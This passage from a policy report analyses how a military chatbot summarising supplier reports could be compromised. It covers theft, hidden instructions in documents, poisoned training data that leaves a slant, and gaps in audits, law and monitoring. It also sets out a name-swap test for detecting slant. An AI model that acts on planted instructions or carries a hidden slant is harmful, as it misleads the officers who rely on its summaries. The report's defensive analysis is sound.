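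The audit did not examine GenAI.mil or report any deliberate tampering. It matters here because the same office has connected its library of policy documents to GenAI.mil, and because Advana already offers its own AI tools. In May 2026 the auditors found only limited examples of senior leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data. But the data may become more important. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that Hegseth has ordered a new War Data Platform for fighting and intelligence work, separate from the financial data.

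The findings also show a weakness in one of the officer's best protections, which is comparing the supplier's report with the army's own delivery records. If those records pass through a system like Advana, a transfer error could remove some of the late deliveries without the records' owners being told. Someone who kept special access after their contract ended could also remove them on purpose. A person reading the raw table might notice a gap, but a chatbot could easily turn the incomplete table into a fluent paragraph about good performance.

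The auditors suggested a banner to warn users when data might be inaccurate or incomplete. The warning would help the officer only if it were attached to the data itself, because someone who reads a chatbot's answer never sees the page where the banner appears.

Fixing all twelve problems would not stop someone from carefully falsifying data in the source systems, because the auditors checked whether data arrived intact but not whether it was true to begin with.

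### Duties in law

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may waive any safeguard that isn't required by statute. The department applies the NIST controls through an internal instruction, so the board might be able to relax them unless another law prevents it. It cannot waive the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI in the department that covers risks including data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The policy was due within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and a report on threats and protections by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a database entry with a machine-written summary. Because the policy extends the department's existing security rules, it could eventually bring some of these risks into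 accreditation.

Section 1513 orders security standards for the AI that the department buys, and Lawfare notes that these will become requirements in all relevant contracts. According to ARI, the standards cover supply chains, tampering, theft and incident reporting, among other subjects. This is the strongest legal protection against the rogue developer Emil Michael warned about, because a vendor that ignored the standards would be breaking its contract.

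The act also bans the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The ban doesn't stop an analyst from using a Chinese model at home. The intelligence agencies have separate duties, including standards for testing AI in common uses. These standards must cover fairness and trustworthiness as well as performance, so they come closer than most of the act to covering what a model writes.

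One section could make it harder to warn people about bad sources. It is meant to keep the department from rating news outlets for accuracy, or paying for a service that does, in military recruiting contracts. NewsGuard, which audited chatbots for claims from the Pravda network, is one such service. The section may not affect GenAI.mil at all, but Congress could object if the department used similar ratings to decide which websites its chatbots may search.

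None of the provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes mentions a chatbot's influence on its users.

### Proposals that are not yet law

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and weaknesses across the Department of Defense (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the programme as the first of its kind. The proposal would also protect people who make certain disclosures, though Wiley found other details vague.

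The subcommittee also wanted stricter rules for AI that could "materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including testing and records that auditors can check. This is one of the few official texts to treat influence as something to regulate, but it would probably not cover decisions unrelated to force, such as a contract for brake pads. The subcommittee also proposed getting new models onto the department's shared platforms faster.

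The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a trial of automated data security tools for AI systems. Such tools generally identify where sensitive data is and who can access it, which helps mainly against theft. The House committee released the final text on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), when it was still a bill.

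Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a separate bill on vendors. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, and report the theft of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of judging them serious. Every 90 days, they would also have to certify that what they had told the Pentagon was still true.

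This would help considerably against tampering inside a vendor but very little against a slanted summary, because a vendor may be unable to see the department's prompts, as Anthropic apparently was. Such a vendor could report the theft of its model weights, but it could not tell whether an officer had received bad advice about truck parts.

### Official advice

The fiscal 2026 act requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states, but this requirement doesn't by itself oblige anyone to follow the guidance.

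In Britain, the main official statement on prompt injection is a blog post by David C of the National Cyber Security Centre. He recommends fixed limits on what a chatbot can do, and tells organisations to expect some risk of prompt injection whatever they buy and to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

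That last piece of advice is the most demanding, and it doesn't settle the officer's case. An army can probably tolerate an occasional bad contract for truck parts if somebody checks the large ones, but it might not tolerate similar failures in a chatbot that briefs a commander on an enemy's intentions. Whoever is responsible for the risk must decide, and David C wants that person to know about the risk before accepting it.

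David C's recommendations follow a technical standard from ETSI, a European standards body, which sets out baseline security requirements for AI. Allied governments can write the same requirements into their contracts, though neither the standard nor the blog post binds a defence ministry by itself. He fears that organisations will wait too long. Attacks on databases through web forms peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases, and safer designs became normal only after a decade of break-ins.

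### The officer's chatbot, layer by layer

The table applies these defences to the officer's twelve reports. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that each defence works as intended.

| Defence | Theft of the reports | One false fact in the summary | A steady slant towards one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Level 5 hosting | Stops most outsiders | Little effect | Makes tampering harder |
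| Limits on what the chatbot can send | Stops most leaks through it | No effect | No effect |
| Signed models and two-person approval of prompts | Little effect | Stops it if the cause is later tampering | Same |
| Training and filters against hidden instructions | Stop many attempts | Stop many hidden instructions but not false dates | May miss a mild one |
| Red teaming | Finds many weaknesses | Finds some | Finds it only if testers ask about the right subject |
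| Checks on incoming data | No effect | Catch damaged records but not believable lies | Little effect |
| Opening the original reports | No effect | Catches most errors in the summary | Catches single cases |

A thief would have to get past several of these defences. Fewer of them stop false information, and which ones help depends on where it came from. If the chatbot leaves out late deliveries, staff can find them by opening the report, but if the supplier printed false dates, staff can detect them only by checking the army's own records. The Advana audit is relevant because the quality of those records then matters more than the security of the chatbot.

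A steady slant is the hardest to catch because each summary can look acceptable on its own. Someone has to review many answers together to see the pattern, and none of the defences in the table makes anyone responsible for doing that.

### Watching for a slant

Testers could look for a slant by swapping names. They would invent pairs of supplier records of equal quality, attach the late supplier's name to one of each pair at random, and ask the chatbot which company to choose. A fair chatbot would pick the late supplier about half the time. If the testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a slant of size d, the number of comparisons they need is roughly

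n ≈ 2/d².

If the chatbot picked the supplier 60% of the time, d would be 0.1, and about 200 comparisons would be enough. Detecting a slant of 3 percentage points would take about 2,200 comparisons, which a computer could still run in an afternoon. That slant is slightly larger than the one that planted comments left behind in Graf and colleagues' largest model after ordinary training.

Choosing which names to test is harder, because the department deals with a huge number of companies, foreign officials and allied units, and an attacker needs to favour only one. Testing 1,000 names for the larger slant would take 200,000 comparisons. At a 5% false alarm rate, each round would wrongly flag about 50 names, which somebody would have to test again.

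This test would find a slant in the weights or the system prompt, unless the slant depended on a cue missing from the test. It would not find a doctored report, because the testers' invented records wouldn't contain the hidden passage. To find one, the platform would have to compare real summaries with their source documents. A second model could do a first check, although a passage that distorted the first model's summary might also distort the second model's check.

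The platform could make such comparisons later only if it kept full records. David C suggests that organisations may need to log all of a model's inputs and outputs. But a complete log of what staff ask is also a valuable target for spies. The department would have to guard the log at least as well as the chatbot, and limit how long it kept the most sensitive parts.

No public description of GenAI.mil seems to mention regular monitoring for influence.

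### Giving users a way to report it

It is also unclear where an officer should report a summary that seems oddly favourable to one company. It is not obviously a security incident, and a help desk would probably treat it as an ordinary mistake. The proposed House programme might provide a route, since it would cover incidents that arise while staff are using AI, depending on how the final rules define an incident. Whistleblower protection could also matter, because an officer may not want to complain about a tool that the defense secretary has told everyone to use.

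President Trump's June memorandum directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These relationships could help the government warn a vendor about a spy, or help a vendor warn the government, but they don't give the officer anyone to call.

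A report button would be easy to add, but somebody would have to sort the reports. If one in every thousand of the platform's roughly half a million near-daily users complained each day, there would be about 500 complaints a day, most of them about harmless errors. Four complaints about the same maker of truck parts would go unnoticed unless software grouped complaints by subject and by the documents the chatbot had read.

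The button should therefore save the officer's comment along with the full answer, the documents used to produce it, the model's version and the system prompt in use at the time. An investigator could then open the supplier's report and find the hidden passage, which would not appear in a screenshot of the summary.
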